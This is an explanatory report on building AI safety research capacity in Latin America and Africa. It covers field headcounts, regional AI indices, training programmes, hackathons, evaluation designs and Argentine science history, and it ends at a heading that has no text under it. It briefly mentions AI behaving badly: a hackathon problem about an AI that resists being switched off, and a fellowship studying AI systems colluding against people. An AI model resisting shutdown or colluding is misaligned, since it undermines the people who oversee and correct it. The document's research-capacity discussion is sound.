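# Building AI safety research capacity outside the major AI hubs

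## What research capacity is and where AI safety research is done

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, mainly from advanced general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT. It includes engineering work, such as stopping a medical chatbot from recommending a lethal dose, and theoretical work, such as studying how people could keep control of a system more capable than they are. Most people who do this work for a living are in a few cities in rich countries, especially around San Francisco and in London. In recent years, small groups in Latin America, Africa and Asia have tried to build their own expertise. Most of their difficulties are familiar from other fields, where science ministries and foundations have struggled for decades with salaries, equipment, emigration and who chooses the research problems.

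### The main terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits its designers or users intend. A misaligned program told to free up space on a laptop might delete family photographs its user wanted to keep. Evaluation means testing a system to find out what it can do and how it behaves, including whether it is dangerous. Like a driving examiner, an evaluator observes performance directly instead of relying on the word of those who did the training. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from an international group, covers evaluation in its opening part on risk assessment, along with loss of control and secure facilities for running tests.

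A hub is a place where AI laboratories, safety organisations and their funders cluster. The World Bank classes a country as middle-income if its national income per person is roughly $1,100 to $14,000 a year. Brazil, for example, builds passenger jets, but millions of its homes have no sewer connection. Mexico, Argentina, India and Kenya are also middle-income, while the Bank classes Chile and Uruguay as high-income.

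Research capacity is the people, positions, money, equipment and contacts that let a place produce research year after year. A place that can do research only while a visiting expert is in town does not have it. Independent expertise also requires that experts can choose their own questions, reach their own conclusions and keep working if any one funder withdraws. Experts who depend on a company for all their funding will find it harder to criticize that company's work than experts who are funded elsewhere.

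### How big the field is, and where

The most careful public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed all the AI safety organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time workers count as one. He arrived at a total of about 1,100 people worldwide, fewer than many hospitals employ. His estimate for 2022 had been 400. Of the 1,100, about 600 worked in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Technical headcount was growing by about 21% a year and would reach roughly 750 by autumn 2026 if that rate held.

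These numbers are rough estimates. McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool, then visited their websites to estimate their staff. Apart Research is on the technical list twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A reader who works at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader, a university researcher, thought the numbers were mostly too low, because many academics do safety research without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese largely agreed with both.

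A fuller count is under way. In spring 2026 MATS, a training programme in Berkeley, commissioned a map of the whole field, with headcount and spending, and planned to publish it later in the year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who gathered the data, explains why nobody has an exact figure. The same person may hold senior roles at several organisations. A charity for young researchers may put 10 to 25% of its effort into AI risk, and someone has to decide how many of its staff to count. Counts of the same organisation can also differ. McAleese credited the China AI Safety and Development Association with ten people, while the contractor described a network of experts with no staff and almost no budget.

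McAleese's lists give no locations, but headquarters are easy to look up. Nine of the ten largest organisations on the technical list are headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 people), the AI company Anthropic (40), the testing organisation METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30). These nine account for 257 of the 620 technical workers then active. The tenth is Apart Research, whose staff work from many countries. Neither list appears to contain an organisation headquartered in Latin America or Africa, though small training groups were already running in Buenos Aires and a few other cities. Counting paid staff at named organisations tends to miss student societies and volunteers, so the true figure for those regions is low but not zero.

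Published papers show the same pattern. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that American universities and companies lead the field, and that Chinese organisations are less prominent in it than in other areas of AI. The American lead is more telling because the study defined safety research broadly, including work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, rather than counting only the topics that Californian laboratories care about.

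### Why build capacity outside the hubs

People in a hub find mentors easily, hear early which ideas have failed, and can change jobs without moving, so concentration is not a fault in itself. Anyone who proposes spending scarce money elsewhere needs a reason. Advocates usually give four, any of which could be false.

One argument for building capacity outside the hubs is that talent goes unused: able people in São Paulo or Nairobi never enter the field because nobody near them works in it and they cannot get a visa or afford to move. If so, programmes in those cities should find recruits who do as well as hub recruits and who would not otherwise have entered the field. If the most able people already move to Berkeley, a local programme will mostly recruit people who would have entered the field anyway.

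Another reason to build capacity elsewhere is that the world needs judgements from people outside a small circle. There is some evidence that the circle is small. The contractor for MATS kept finding the same people in senior roles at different organisations, and learned that they were often funders who had taken leadership or advisory positions in groups they funded. This was not improper, but a second opinion is worth more when it comes from someone with a different funder, and being far from the hubs does not guarantee that. A group in Nairobi that depends on a single Californian grant is no more independent than a group in Berkeley that does the same.

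The argument from local knowledge is that testers who grew up speaking Portuguese or Guaraní, and who know how fraud or election rumours work at home, will catch failures that outsiders miss. This is the easiest of the four arguments to check, because one can compare what local testers find with what a hub team with good translators finds. The argument from legitimacy is that governments and the public will accept warnings and rules about AI more readily if their own experts helped develop them. This seems plausible, though a ministry can ignore a local expert as easily as a foreign one. It is the hardest of the four to check, and few people have tried to measure it.

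### Latin America's general standing in AI

The region already has some AI capacity to build on. ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for the region, and CENIA, Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, publish a yearly index of AI development in each country, known by its Spanish initials, ILIA. The fourth edition, published on October 20, 2026, covers 20 countries and combines 126 indicators under three headings: enabling factors such as connectivity and skills; research, development and adoption; and governance. Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026) gives the scores below, out of 100. In the previous edition, ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025), a country needed more than 60 points to count as a pioneer and at least 35 to count as an adopter.

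| Band | Countries |
|---|---|
| Pioneers | Chile 71.4, Brazil 68.4, Uruguay 67.0 |
| Adopters | Colombia 56.8, Costa Rica 56.0, Argentina 55.6, Peru 52.7, Mexico 52.0, Ecuador 51.8, Dominican Republic 45.1, Panama 39.3, El Salvador 37.9, Trinidad and Tobago 35.5 |
| Explorers | Seven countries, among them Paraguay 32.6 and Jamaica 32.4 |

Two of the three pioneers are high-income countries, which leaves Brazil as the only middle-income one at the top.

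The region looks strongest in education. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that all 20 countries offer master's degrees in AI, 14 offer doctorates, and 65% have at least one specialised AI research centre, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy in force or in preparation, but only Brazil and Colombia have set aside a budget for theirs. Argentina similarly scores higher for governance (70.3 points) than for research, development and adoption (48.4).

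Hardware is scarcer still, and Brazil has 87.7% of the region's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. For the first time, ECLAC and CENIA compared the region with five outside countries, Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore. These countries have on average about 29 times as many GPUs per million inhabitants, according to Canal-AR. The region also attracts little private investment. It produces 6.6% of world output but receives 1.12% of world investment in AI, according to *Latin America and the Caribbean accelerate the adoption of artificial intelligence*, an account of the 2025 edition by RedCLARA, the region's academic computer network.

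The scores cover AI in general, so a country could rise in the table by training data scientists for its banks without having anyone who works on alignment. The scores do suggest that a safety group in Santiago or São Paulo can recruit from real computer science departments, and that it will have more trouble getting chips and money for salaries than finding students.

### Basalla's three stages

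*The Spread of Western Science*, a 1967 article by the historian George Basalla, gives the best-known account of how science spreads from a few centres to other countries. It proposes three stages. In the first, European visitors survey a new land and take its plants and minerals home to study. In the second, which Basalla called colonial science, local people do research but train abroad, publish in foreign journals, seek honours from foreign societies and work on problems that others have chosen. The country need not legally be a colony, and Basalla included Russia and Japan in this stage. In the third, local scientists struggle to build an independent tradition, so that researchers can train, publish, earn a living and win recognition at home. Basalla wrote that this requires, among other things, science teaching at every level, government support, national societies and journals, a respected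 place for scientists in society, and an industry able to supply instruments.

A student in Buenos Aires is a colonial scientist in Basalla's sense if they take an AI safety course written in London, adopt a question from a Berkeley reading list and hope for a job in either city.

Historians took the model apart all the same, and the single path was what they objected to most. Mexico does not fit it. The Spanish crown opened a mining college in Mexico City in 1792, with serious chemists on its staff, and in 1801 one of them, Andrés Manuel del Río, discovered the element now called vanadium. After independence came decades of war and empty treasuries, and Mexican science lost much of this ground. A country can go backwards. (Del Río also lost the credit. A chemist in Paris wrongly declared the new metal to be chromium, del Río accepted the verdict, and a Swede rediscovered it in 1830.)

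Roy MacLeod, a historian of science in the British Empire, argued in 1982 that the centre also moves, since colonies changed what scientists in London did and some became centres themselves. Kapil Raj went further in *Relocating Modern Science* (2007), showing how Indian and British surveyors, scholars and interpreters made knowledge together rather than importing it finished from Europe. Basalla had conceded that China and India had their own old scientific traditions, but his model treated them only as sources of resistance.

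Peru is perhaps the most encouraging case. After an expedition to the Andes in 1921–22, the British physiologist Joseph Barcroft concluded that people who live at high altitude are physically and mentally impaired. Carlos Monge and colleagues in Lima set out to prove him wrong, and built a school of high-altitude research whose work scientists elsewhere had to read. The historian Marcos Cueto has described how they did this in a poor country that lacked most of what Basalla thought necessary. Their advantage was that they were better placed to answer this question than anyone in Cambridge.

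Basalla's list of requirements has held up better than the sequence. The items are real, but places acquire them in different orders, some do without several, and any of them can be lost.

### The working parts

Research capacity in AI safety has nine parts, which the career of a hypothetical student in Córdoba can illustrate. Someone has to find and train her, and the courses, fellowships and events that do this are called field-building. She then needs a permanent post, at an institution that will still exist in ten years, and research grants, which in this field come largely from foreign philanthropy. If she finds neither, she will probably leave and join the diaspora, the researchers from a country who live and work abroad. Some of them later come home as returnees, and others help from a distance. Conferences, schools and research visits connect researchers who remain in the country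 to the rest of the field.

Her experiments require AI models and compute, the computing power needed to train, run or study them. Anyone can download, run and study an open-weight model, because its makers have released its trained parameters. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are mostly available only through their owners' paid services. Foreign funders, journals or collaborators may also in effect choose her research question. This is called agenda dependence, an old subject of Latin American theories of academic dependency. Living in Córdoba should help her most with safety testing in local languages and settings. Her government may set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced systems and advises on their risks, and send her to meet its counterparts abroad.

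### How to tell whether a programme worked

For most of these parts, the best evidence comes from older sciences, and much of it rests on three study designs. An invented example shows how they differ. A science council funds some applicants and rejects others. Over the next three years, the funded applicants publish an average of seven papers each, and the rejected applicants publish three. The gap of four papers overstates the grant's effect, because the council picked people who were already doing well.

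With difference-in-differences, the analyst compares changes instead of levels. In the three years before the competition, the winners had published four papers each and the others two. The winners' output then rose by three papers each and the others' by one, so the analyst credits the grant with the difference of two papers. This is right only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the grant. That assumption would fail if the council were good at picking researchers whose output was about to rise anyway.

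With matching, the analyst compares each winner with an unsuccessful applicant of the same age and field who also had four earlier papers. If the matched applicants go on to publish 5.5 papers on average, the estimated effect of the grant falls to 1.5 papers. The winners and their matches can still differ in ways nobody recorded, such as ambition or having a well-connected supervisor.

Regression discontinuity needs a cut-off. Suppose the council scored proposals out of 100 and funded everything from 70 up. An applicant with 70 points is hardly better than one with 69, so which of them got funded is close to luck. If people just above the cut-off publish six papers and people just below it publish five, the grant added about one paper. This is usually the most convincing of the three estimates, but also the narrowest, because it is based on borderline applicants and provides little evidence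 about the strongest ones. It fails if reviewers raise their favourites' scores to get them past the cut-off.

All three designs mislead when a programme affects people who did not take part in it, which is called a spillover. If grant winners share their new equipment with the applicants who lost, the losers publish more too, and the grant looks less useful than it was. The designs also need large samples. A national council may have thousands of applicants, but an AI safety course may have only twenty students. Its organisers can seldom do more than report where the graduates went, which does not show what those students would have done without the course.

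The example uses paper counts because papers are easy to count, but these counts miss a lot of research capacity. If two people in Montevideo supply data for a thirty-author paper led from Berkeley, Uruguay gets credit for one publication, the same as if they had conceived and led it. A Chilean who publishes from London adds to Britain's total. The big databases favour English-language journals, and safety researchers put much of their work in blog posts, software and test sets instead. The gap is widest in evaluation. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a model and reports it privately to the company, which then fixes it, has done excellent work but may have published nothing that year.

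## Finding and training new researchers

A student in Buenos Aires can now go from a first class in AI safety to a first paper without leaving the city. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) has run courses there since 2024 and has more than 250 people in its WhatsApp group. Sixteen volunteers run it, mostly without pay. A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region for *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026) found nothing else there so close to a structured route into the field. Condor Camp, a Brazilian programme that was once better known, has closed.

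### From a first class to a first paper

Newcomers start with a 13-week introductory course, according to BAISH's *Our Programs*. Each week they read for two or three hours at home, then discuss the reading for two and a half hours on Friday afternoon. BAISH gives a certificate to those who attend seven of the nine sessions and finish a small project with a mentor's help. The course takes 60 to 70 hours in total, and applicants need good English. By mid-2026 BAISH had taught eight groups with material from BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that writes AI safety courses, and had run four courses of an older design. Together these reached just over 80 people, or about seven per group.

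Students who want to do research move on to a Tuesday workshop, where they rewrite the code behind a recent safety paper and try to reproduce its results. According to BAISH's *AIS Research Workshop*, they should expect about three hours of preparation a week on top of the session. Copying a published experiment is a sensible way to learn because students already know what the results should be, so if theirs differ, there is a mistake to find.

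Research sprints come next. Most are hackathons, contests in which small teams try to finish a project in a weekend. Apart Research, which has staff in many countries, runs AI safety hackathons several times a year.

The last step is a scholarship called AI Safety Argentina (AISAR). Scholars spend 20 hours a week for six months on a research project, for instance in evaluation or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). They receive $600 a month and a computing budget. Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé organised the scholarship at the University of Buenos Aires. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) describes a plan to pair students with established researchers at the university's Institute of Computer Science. Six scholars took part in the second half of 2025, and BAISH has announced 15 places for the second cohort.

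AISAR began with training abroad. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, reports that Martinez Suñé started planning the scholarship as a direct result of taking part in its 2024 programme.

Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $77,000 grant for AISAR in March 2025. If the whole grant went on the first six scholars, each cost about $12,800, made up of a $3,600 stipend and about $9,200 for computing, staff and everything else. The grant is unlikely to have covered both cohorts, because stipends for all 21 scholars would take $75,600 of it. A cohort of 15 should cost less per scholar than a cohort of six, since it needs much the same organisers.

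MATS, the Berkeley training programme, pays its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks and gives each a computing budget of $8,000 a month. That comes to about $30,000 a fellow before housing, meals and travel. An AISAR scholar works more hours, roughly 520 against 400, for less than half the money. However, MATS fellows get mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, a benefit that is hard to value in dollars.

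BAISH lists three papers, a master's thesis and three hackathon reports by people connected with it, all dated between June and November 2025. It credits none of them to AISAR, and all seven appeared before the first scholars had finished their six months. The list is therefore evidence that the community produces research, but it doesn't show whether the scholarship does.

Some of the research is good. Eitan Sprejer, one of BAISH's founders, led a test of feature steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal representations instead of rewording its instructions. Sprejer reports that the method changed the behaviour but reduced accuracy on 171 exam questions, from 66% to 46% for a small open-weight model and from 87% to 73% for a larger one. This is useful to anyone considering the technique for a real product, and the experiment did not require access to a company's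 private systems.

Sprejer's career also shows how loosely people follow the four steps. Sprejer had a physics degree and had already worked as an AI scientist before taking second place in one of Apart's hackathons in 2025, which led to an Apart fellowship. The project became a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper described a way to combine the verdicts of several AI judges to better match human preferences. By late 2025 Sprejer was also an AISAR scholar, working with a research fellow at Anthropic. As a founder, Sprejer is not a typical newcomer, and the decisive opening came from Apart rather than a local course.

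BAISH reports helping 20 members into outside fellowships and training programmes, and at least five into full-time jobs in AI safety. Eight of the 20 went to ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, and a bootcamp place is a much smaller achievement than a job. The five include BAISH's own directors, who did not need its introductory course, and some of the others may already have been on their way into the field. Dividing five by the course's 80 participants would therefore not give a reliable success rate, and BAISH has not published how many of the 80 finished the course.

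### The June 2026 hackathon

From June 19 to 21, 2026, Apart and local groups ran the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, with venues in 17 cities across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, AI security, responsible AI or governance, and they submitted 216 reports.

The fullest account is *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026), which includes a budget and a long list of mistakes. The hub's main organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, wrote it. The hub had about 40 places, and 179 people applied. Each had to name a problem to work on and a first approach to it. The organiser accepted about 60, expecting some to drop out, and 33 turned up at a rented house on the Friday. Of these, 25 submitted work, in 11 reports.

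The Bogotá weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee and $310 per report. That excludes six weeks of the organiser's evenings and weekends, the participants' own computing bills, and the prizes, judging and website, which Apart covered for all the cities. BAISH budgets $3,000 a month for a full-time senior organiser in Buenos Aires. Paying the Bogotá organiser half that rate for six weeks would raise the cost to about $170 per attendee, which is still cheap.

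Bogotá did well in the judging. One of its two winning teams built a dataset of attacks that Colombian armed groups carried out with modified commercial drones, and the other studied which steps in a model's reasoning carry social bias. Two more projects got honourable mentions. The prizes somewhat overstate how well the city did, because Apart reserved three of the six for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa, so Bogotá's winners had to beat only teams from their own region. But Apart also ranked all 216 reports together, and six of Bogotá's 11 came in the top fifth, compared with about two for an average city.

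AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (2026) describes events in Mérida and Guadalajara, which a few people joined online. Most participants were students or early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before.

| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Attended | 33 | 65 |
| Reports | 11 | 19 |
| Cost | about $3,430 | about $2,300 |
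| Cost per person attending | $104 | $35 |
| Cost per report | about $310 | about $120 |
| Reports in the top fifth worldwide | 6 | 1 |

Mexico spent far less per participant than Bogotá, partly because universities and a state innovation centre lent rooms for free. But Bogotá spent about $570 for each report in the top fifth, while Mexico spent $2,300 in total and produced one. The most likely reason is that Bogotá was more selective. It rejected two thirds of applicants and favoured people who already knew something about AI safety, while the Mexican groups aimed to reach beginners. Bogotá is probably the better model for producing papers, and Mexico for introducing students to the field. One Mexican team did go on to Apart's fellowship, with a project on AI regulation for a middle power.

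Results from the other cities add a little more evidence. Despite the city's many courses, none of the seven reports from Buenos Aires won anything, though three reached the top fifth. Teams from the 17 host cities wrote 129 reports, of which 30 (23%) placed in the top fifth. Teams from elsewhere wrote 87, of which about 13 (15%) did. Working in the same room may help, but keen people may also be more likely to live near a venue or travel to one. Participants reported their own locations, and some of those in host cities may have worked from home.

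Participants were enthusiastic, and 14 of the 16 people in Bogotá who answered Apart's survey afterwards said they were trying to move into AI safety. The organiser advised treating this result with caution, which seems right. The answers are poor evidence of what participants will be doing in 2028, because half of them did not respond and those who did had just spent a weekend with new friends, some working until five in the morning.

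All these accounts come from organisers describing their own events, often while looking for money to run another. None includes long-term follow-up or a comparison with similar people who did not attend. Rejected applicants could provide that comparison, and the Bogotá organisers alone turned down about 120. If organisers in the host cities scored applications in the same way and checked two years later on people near the cut-off, they could run a regression discontinuity test. Allocating the last few places by lottery would be better still, and would cost almost nothing.

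In February 2023, students at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile held what may have been South America's first AI safety hackathon. They called it a "Thinkathon" to attract people who could not program. Forty people attended in person and ten joined online, and they produced 13 proposals. About half of the participants had not yet started their first year at university, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey had never heard of AI safety.

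The organisers offered a mix of problems, including two from an international prize competition, one of them about how to build an AI system that does not resist being switched off. Over three-quarters of the teams chose one of these two, and most quickly got stuck. The teams that took first and third place chose a smaller problem, running experiments to test how honest a language model was. The organisers had planned to move people from the hackathon into a course, but they opened applications late and thought afterwards that they should have followed up faster. The Mexican organisers prepared their beginners better, with talks in the months beforehand and a three-hour practice round on the first day. The practice round showed that many participants expected to build a product rather than do research, while mentors still had time to redirect them.

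### The Cape Town fellowship

AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026, with money and research oversight from the Cooperative AI Foundation and help from the University of Cape Town. The fellowship focused on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together while avoiding problems such as AI systems colluding against people. University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, each with $3,000 a month, flights and housing. More than 1,000 people applied, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, and ten took part.

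Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) lists mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto, among others. Two fellows built a tool to test whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in a debate. Another, Omer Abead, designed a test of whether agents can identify when it is appropriate to share private information.

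It is less clear how much of this builds capacity in Africa. The ten fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African, and most of the named mentors work in North America or Europe. The fellowship looks like a hub programme held in an African city, and its lasting local benefit is probably that its staff now know how to run one. That experience may be useful, since PIBBSS chose Cape Town for its own first winter fellowship, from November 2026 to February 2027.

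### Would they have found their way anyway?

Renan Araújo, who worked on Condor Camp, raised an objection to this kind of programme in 2023: the most talented people would find openings abroad whether or not anyone trained them at home.

Mathematics offers the best test of this, because the International Mathematical Olympiad scores teenagers from rich and poor countries on the same scale. Countries send teams of up to six school students, who attempt six hard problems and can each score up to 42 points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000, recording who had earned a doctorate in mathematics and counting each person's publications and citations up to 2015.

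Olympiad scores predicted later research output. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6% more publications, and gold medallists with doctorates did better on average than other graduates of the ten best mathematics departments. Agarwal and Gaule compared competitors who had the same score in the same year but came from countries with different income levels. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from rich countries, and only about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. They also published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations.

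The gap was smaller for most of Latin America. Agarwal and Gaule used the World Bank's income groups for 2000, when Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were upper-middle-income countries. That group's shortfall in publications was about 8%, so an organiser in Buenos Aires who quotes the 34% figure overstates the local problem about fourfold. The shortfall was about 19% for lower-middle-income countries, which then included Colombia and Peru. (These percentages come from a logarithmic scale. Converting them exactly would shrink the larger ones, turning 34% into about 29%.)

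Even so, the study is strong evidence that talented students don't always find their way into research. These students had travelled abroad to compete, and any university could find their names on a public list. If some of them still didn't end up in research, talented students who never went to an Olympiad are likely to miss out more often. Medallists from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were also no more likely than those from rich countries to work in other academic fields or to have a visible job in industry, so moves into those careers don't explain why fewer of them became mathematicians.

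Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why it happened. Universities at home may have been weak, or families may have needed the money from a better-paid career. Some students may also have trained so hard for the contest that their scores overstated their ability. Someone in Córdoba with good English and a laptop now has many more openings than an Olympiad medallist had in 1990. For example, SPAR, a part-time online programme that pairs beginners with safety researchers, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and four BAISH members have had places on it.

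Whether a course would have helped the people who dropped out is a separate question. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) tested this with 620 gifted students from 44 countries. About half, chosen at random, got an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The others got equivalent materials to study alone. The comparison is close to the choice BAISH's students face, since anyone can read about AI safety online without joining a class.

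The course raised final exam results by 0.16 standard deviations, a small gain that would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th if marks follow a bell curve. Roughly half the students who got a place barely took part. Because places were assigned at random, Agarwal and Gaule could estimate the effect on those who took part fully, which was four times as large (0.66 standard deviations). The students' background and earlier results explained only about a tenth of the differences in how much they engaged.

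If organisers cannot tell in advance who will persist, it makes sense to offer a cheap first course to many people and spend larger sums only on those who finish. BAISH roughly follows this approach. The case for it is weakest for the most accomplished students. Sprejer had done an internship at the Weizmann Institute in Israel before BAISH existed, and would quite possibly have found a way into AI safety without it. Araújo's objection probably holds for a few people like Sprejer, and for far fewer of the other students who come to a Friday class.

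### Does the training feed AI companies instead?

Araújo also objected that safety training may supply workers for AI capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Someone who learns to run experiments on language models can use the same skill to improve them. Araújo had met people who were persuaded by arguments about AI risk, left a poorer country to train, and ended up doing capabilities research at an AI company. At least three others, at a conference about doing good, wanted to talk about building AI apps.

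Araújo acknowledged that the evidence was anecdotal. The jobs BAISH names are at the research contractor Equistamp, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Apart, none of which builds frontier models. But a group that wants funding for AI safety has a strong reason to name those jobs first.

By Stephen McAleese's count, about 1,100 people worked on AI safety worldwide in 2025, so one more person enlarges the field by nearly a tenth of a percent. AI companies employ many times that number of engineers, so one more makes little difference to them. A programme could therefore lose several graduates to capabilities work for each one it sends into safety and still do more good than harm, if those it loses are fairly ordinary engineers. The argument is weaker if the best graduates go into capabilities work, because a few exceptional people can make a large difference to an AI company.

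It is hard to count how many graduates leave safety work, because some companies both research safety and build frontier models. Anthropic, for example, builds frontier models and has put more than 200 people through its safety fellowship since early 2025. A graduate from Bogotá who joins such a company might spend the first year testing models for dangerous behaviour and the second making them faster. To track these moves, organisers would have to ask all former students every year which team they work on, including those who never found a job in safety. BAISH has published where its successful graduates went, but not what the rest of its 80 students are doing now.

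## Permanent posts and research institutions

A city that runs a good training course for ten years may have no more AI safety researchers than it had after two, if graduates soon move on to other work. The number working at any time is roughly the number who start each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. Suppose, for illustration, that fifteen people finish a scholarship each year and leave the field after eighteen months. About 22 are then active at any time, however long the scholarship runs. If three of each fifteen instead found posts they kept for 25 years, 30 people would hold such posts after ten years, and the total would keep growing until it reached 75.

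A salaried post lets a researcher take on a question that needs three years and stay long enough to supervise newer researchers. A doctoral programme supplies those researchers by keeping each student on one problem for four or five years, under a supervisor who has to read the results. An AISAR scholarship, by comparison, lasts six months. A laboratory keeps working code, equipment and knowledge of what has already failed, which researchers would otherwise take with them when they leave. A researcher with a post but no laboratory can still write good papers, but the work tends to stop when that person retires or emigrates.

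More than once, Argentine scientists have built all of these and governments have broken them up, so the country's history is a useful guide to what lasts.

### Physiology under Bernardo Houssay

In 1919 the University of Buenos Aires appointed its first full-time professor, the physiologist Bernardo Houssay. Most of its medical professors were practising doctors who taught and did research for a few hours a week. Houssay promised to work only for the university if he won the chair of physiology. The contest ended in a tie, and a progressive dean chose him, as Cueto recounts in *Laboratory Styles in Argentine Physiology* (1994).

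Houssay turned one post into many by accepting a heavier teaching load in return for staff and research money from the university. By 1921 his course had 1,250 students, far more than the laboratories could hold. He picked the best of them as *monitores*, student assistants who ran demonstrations and helped with experiments for little or no pay. Many later got paid positions. By 1940 his Institute of Physiology had 130 instructors.

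The research suited a laboratory with many assistants and little equipment. Houssay and his assistants worked in a line to operate on toads. One assistant gave the anaesthetic, the next cut the skin, Houssay removed the pancreas and another assistant sewed up the animal. Toads were cheap, and the city and its slaughterhouses donated dogs and glands. With these methods the institute showed that the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, plays a part in diabetes, which most physiologists then blamed on the pancreas alone. Dogs without a pancreas seldom lived more than three weeks without insulin, but those that had also lost the pituitary lived for six to nine months.

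Training researchers abroad did not create permanent posts for them when they returned. Juan Lewis, the first of Houssay's students to win a fellowship from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, went to Harvard in 1925. By 1928 he was back in Buenos Aires in a temporary job, with no prospect of a permanent one. He found a post outside the capital in 1931, when he became the first full-time professor of physiology at the medical school in Rosario, where he built an institute with 21 staff. Oscar Orías, another Rockefeller fellow, took over physiology in Córdoba in 1934, after Houssay had argued against the usual practice of hiring a European on a temporary contract. Houssay thought the Europeans saw these contracts as interruptions of their careers at home, and that the practice discouraged Argentines who would have stayed.

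By Cueto's figures, the Rockefeller Foundation gave Argentine physiology $193,336 in grants between 1933 and 1960, about 85% of it after 1940. By then the university had been paying Houssay's salary for two decades. The foundation's fellowships mattered earlier, but its grants mostly enlarged a school that Argentine salaries had already built.

### The dismissals of 1943

In June 1943 the army seized power. In October, 150 intellectuals and professors signed a manifesto calling for democracy, and the government dismissed those who held public posts. Houssay, Lewis and Orías all lost their chairs. Working in three cities did not protect them, because the state paid for all three institutes.

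Houssay refused offers from abroad, and five months later he opened a private laboratory, the Institute of Biology and Experimental Medicine, in a house in Buenos Aires. The family of his colleague Eduardo Braun Menéndez had bought the house and lent it free of charge. Donations in 1944 came to about $34,000 (Hurtado and Fernández, 2013, *Institutos privados de investigación “pura” versus políticas públicas de ciencia y tecnología*). Houssay decided to accept money only from Argentine sources, so that opponents could not attack him for taking foreign money, and to accept only equipment and publications from abroad. American colleagues set up a fund to replace the library he had lost. It raised just over $1,500 from 247 donations, enough for five years of subscriptions to 18 journals.

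Houssay doubted that private laboratories could last. When the government reinstated the professors in 1945, he went back to the university and scolded younger colleagues who preferred to stay independent. He wrote to one of them that a country's scientific future depended on its universities, and that permanent money for private laboratories was very hard to find. In 1946 the government forced him out again. By 1947 more than a thousand professors, about 40% of the country's total, had lost or left their jobs. Houssay's group responded by opening three more private institutes.

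| Opened | City | Director | Main private backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1944 | Buenos Aires | Bernardo Houssay | Sauberán Foundation, Braun Menéndez family |
| March 1947 | Córdoba | Oscar Orías | Sauberán Foundation, Ferreyra family (lime producers) |
| November 1947 | Buenos Aires | Luis Leloir | Jaime Campomar (textile manufacturer) |
| December 1948 | Rosario | Juan Lewis | Local subscribers |

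In October 1947 Houssay won a share of the Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine, the first Nobel in science for a Latin American. The prize was for work on the pituitary that his group had mostly done at the university before 1943, so it is better evidence for the full-time chair than for the private institutes. Leloir's career is better evidence for the institutes. He started at one with $25,000 a year from Campomar, built one of his instruments out of a toy train, and won the chemistry prize in 1970 for research he had done there.

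Going private also left Houssay without medical students to serve as *monitores*, so he could not run experiments on the old scale. His methods were becoming dated, and Cueto thinks his fame as an opponent of the regime hid this from outsiders. By the late 1950s some of his students were leaving for steadier jobs abroad.

After another coup removed President Juan Perón in 1955, Houssay and his allies drafted the plan for a national research council. The government created CONICET in February 1958, giving it the assets and administrative staff of a council that Perón had set up, and Houssay ran it until he died in 1971. The private institutes joined the public research system over the following years, so Houssay had been right about permanent funding. Hurtado and Fernández, however, think the long quarrel with Perón left Argentina with academic science that was respected abroad but had little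 connection to the country's social and economic needs.

Physiology survived 1943 because its senior researchers had worked together for years, their experiments could be done in a house, and they had rich Argentine friends. Historians write about this case because it survived, but most of the thousand other professors had nobody to buy them a building.

### Computing at the University of Buenos Aires

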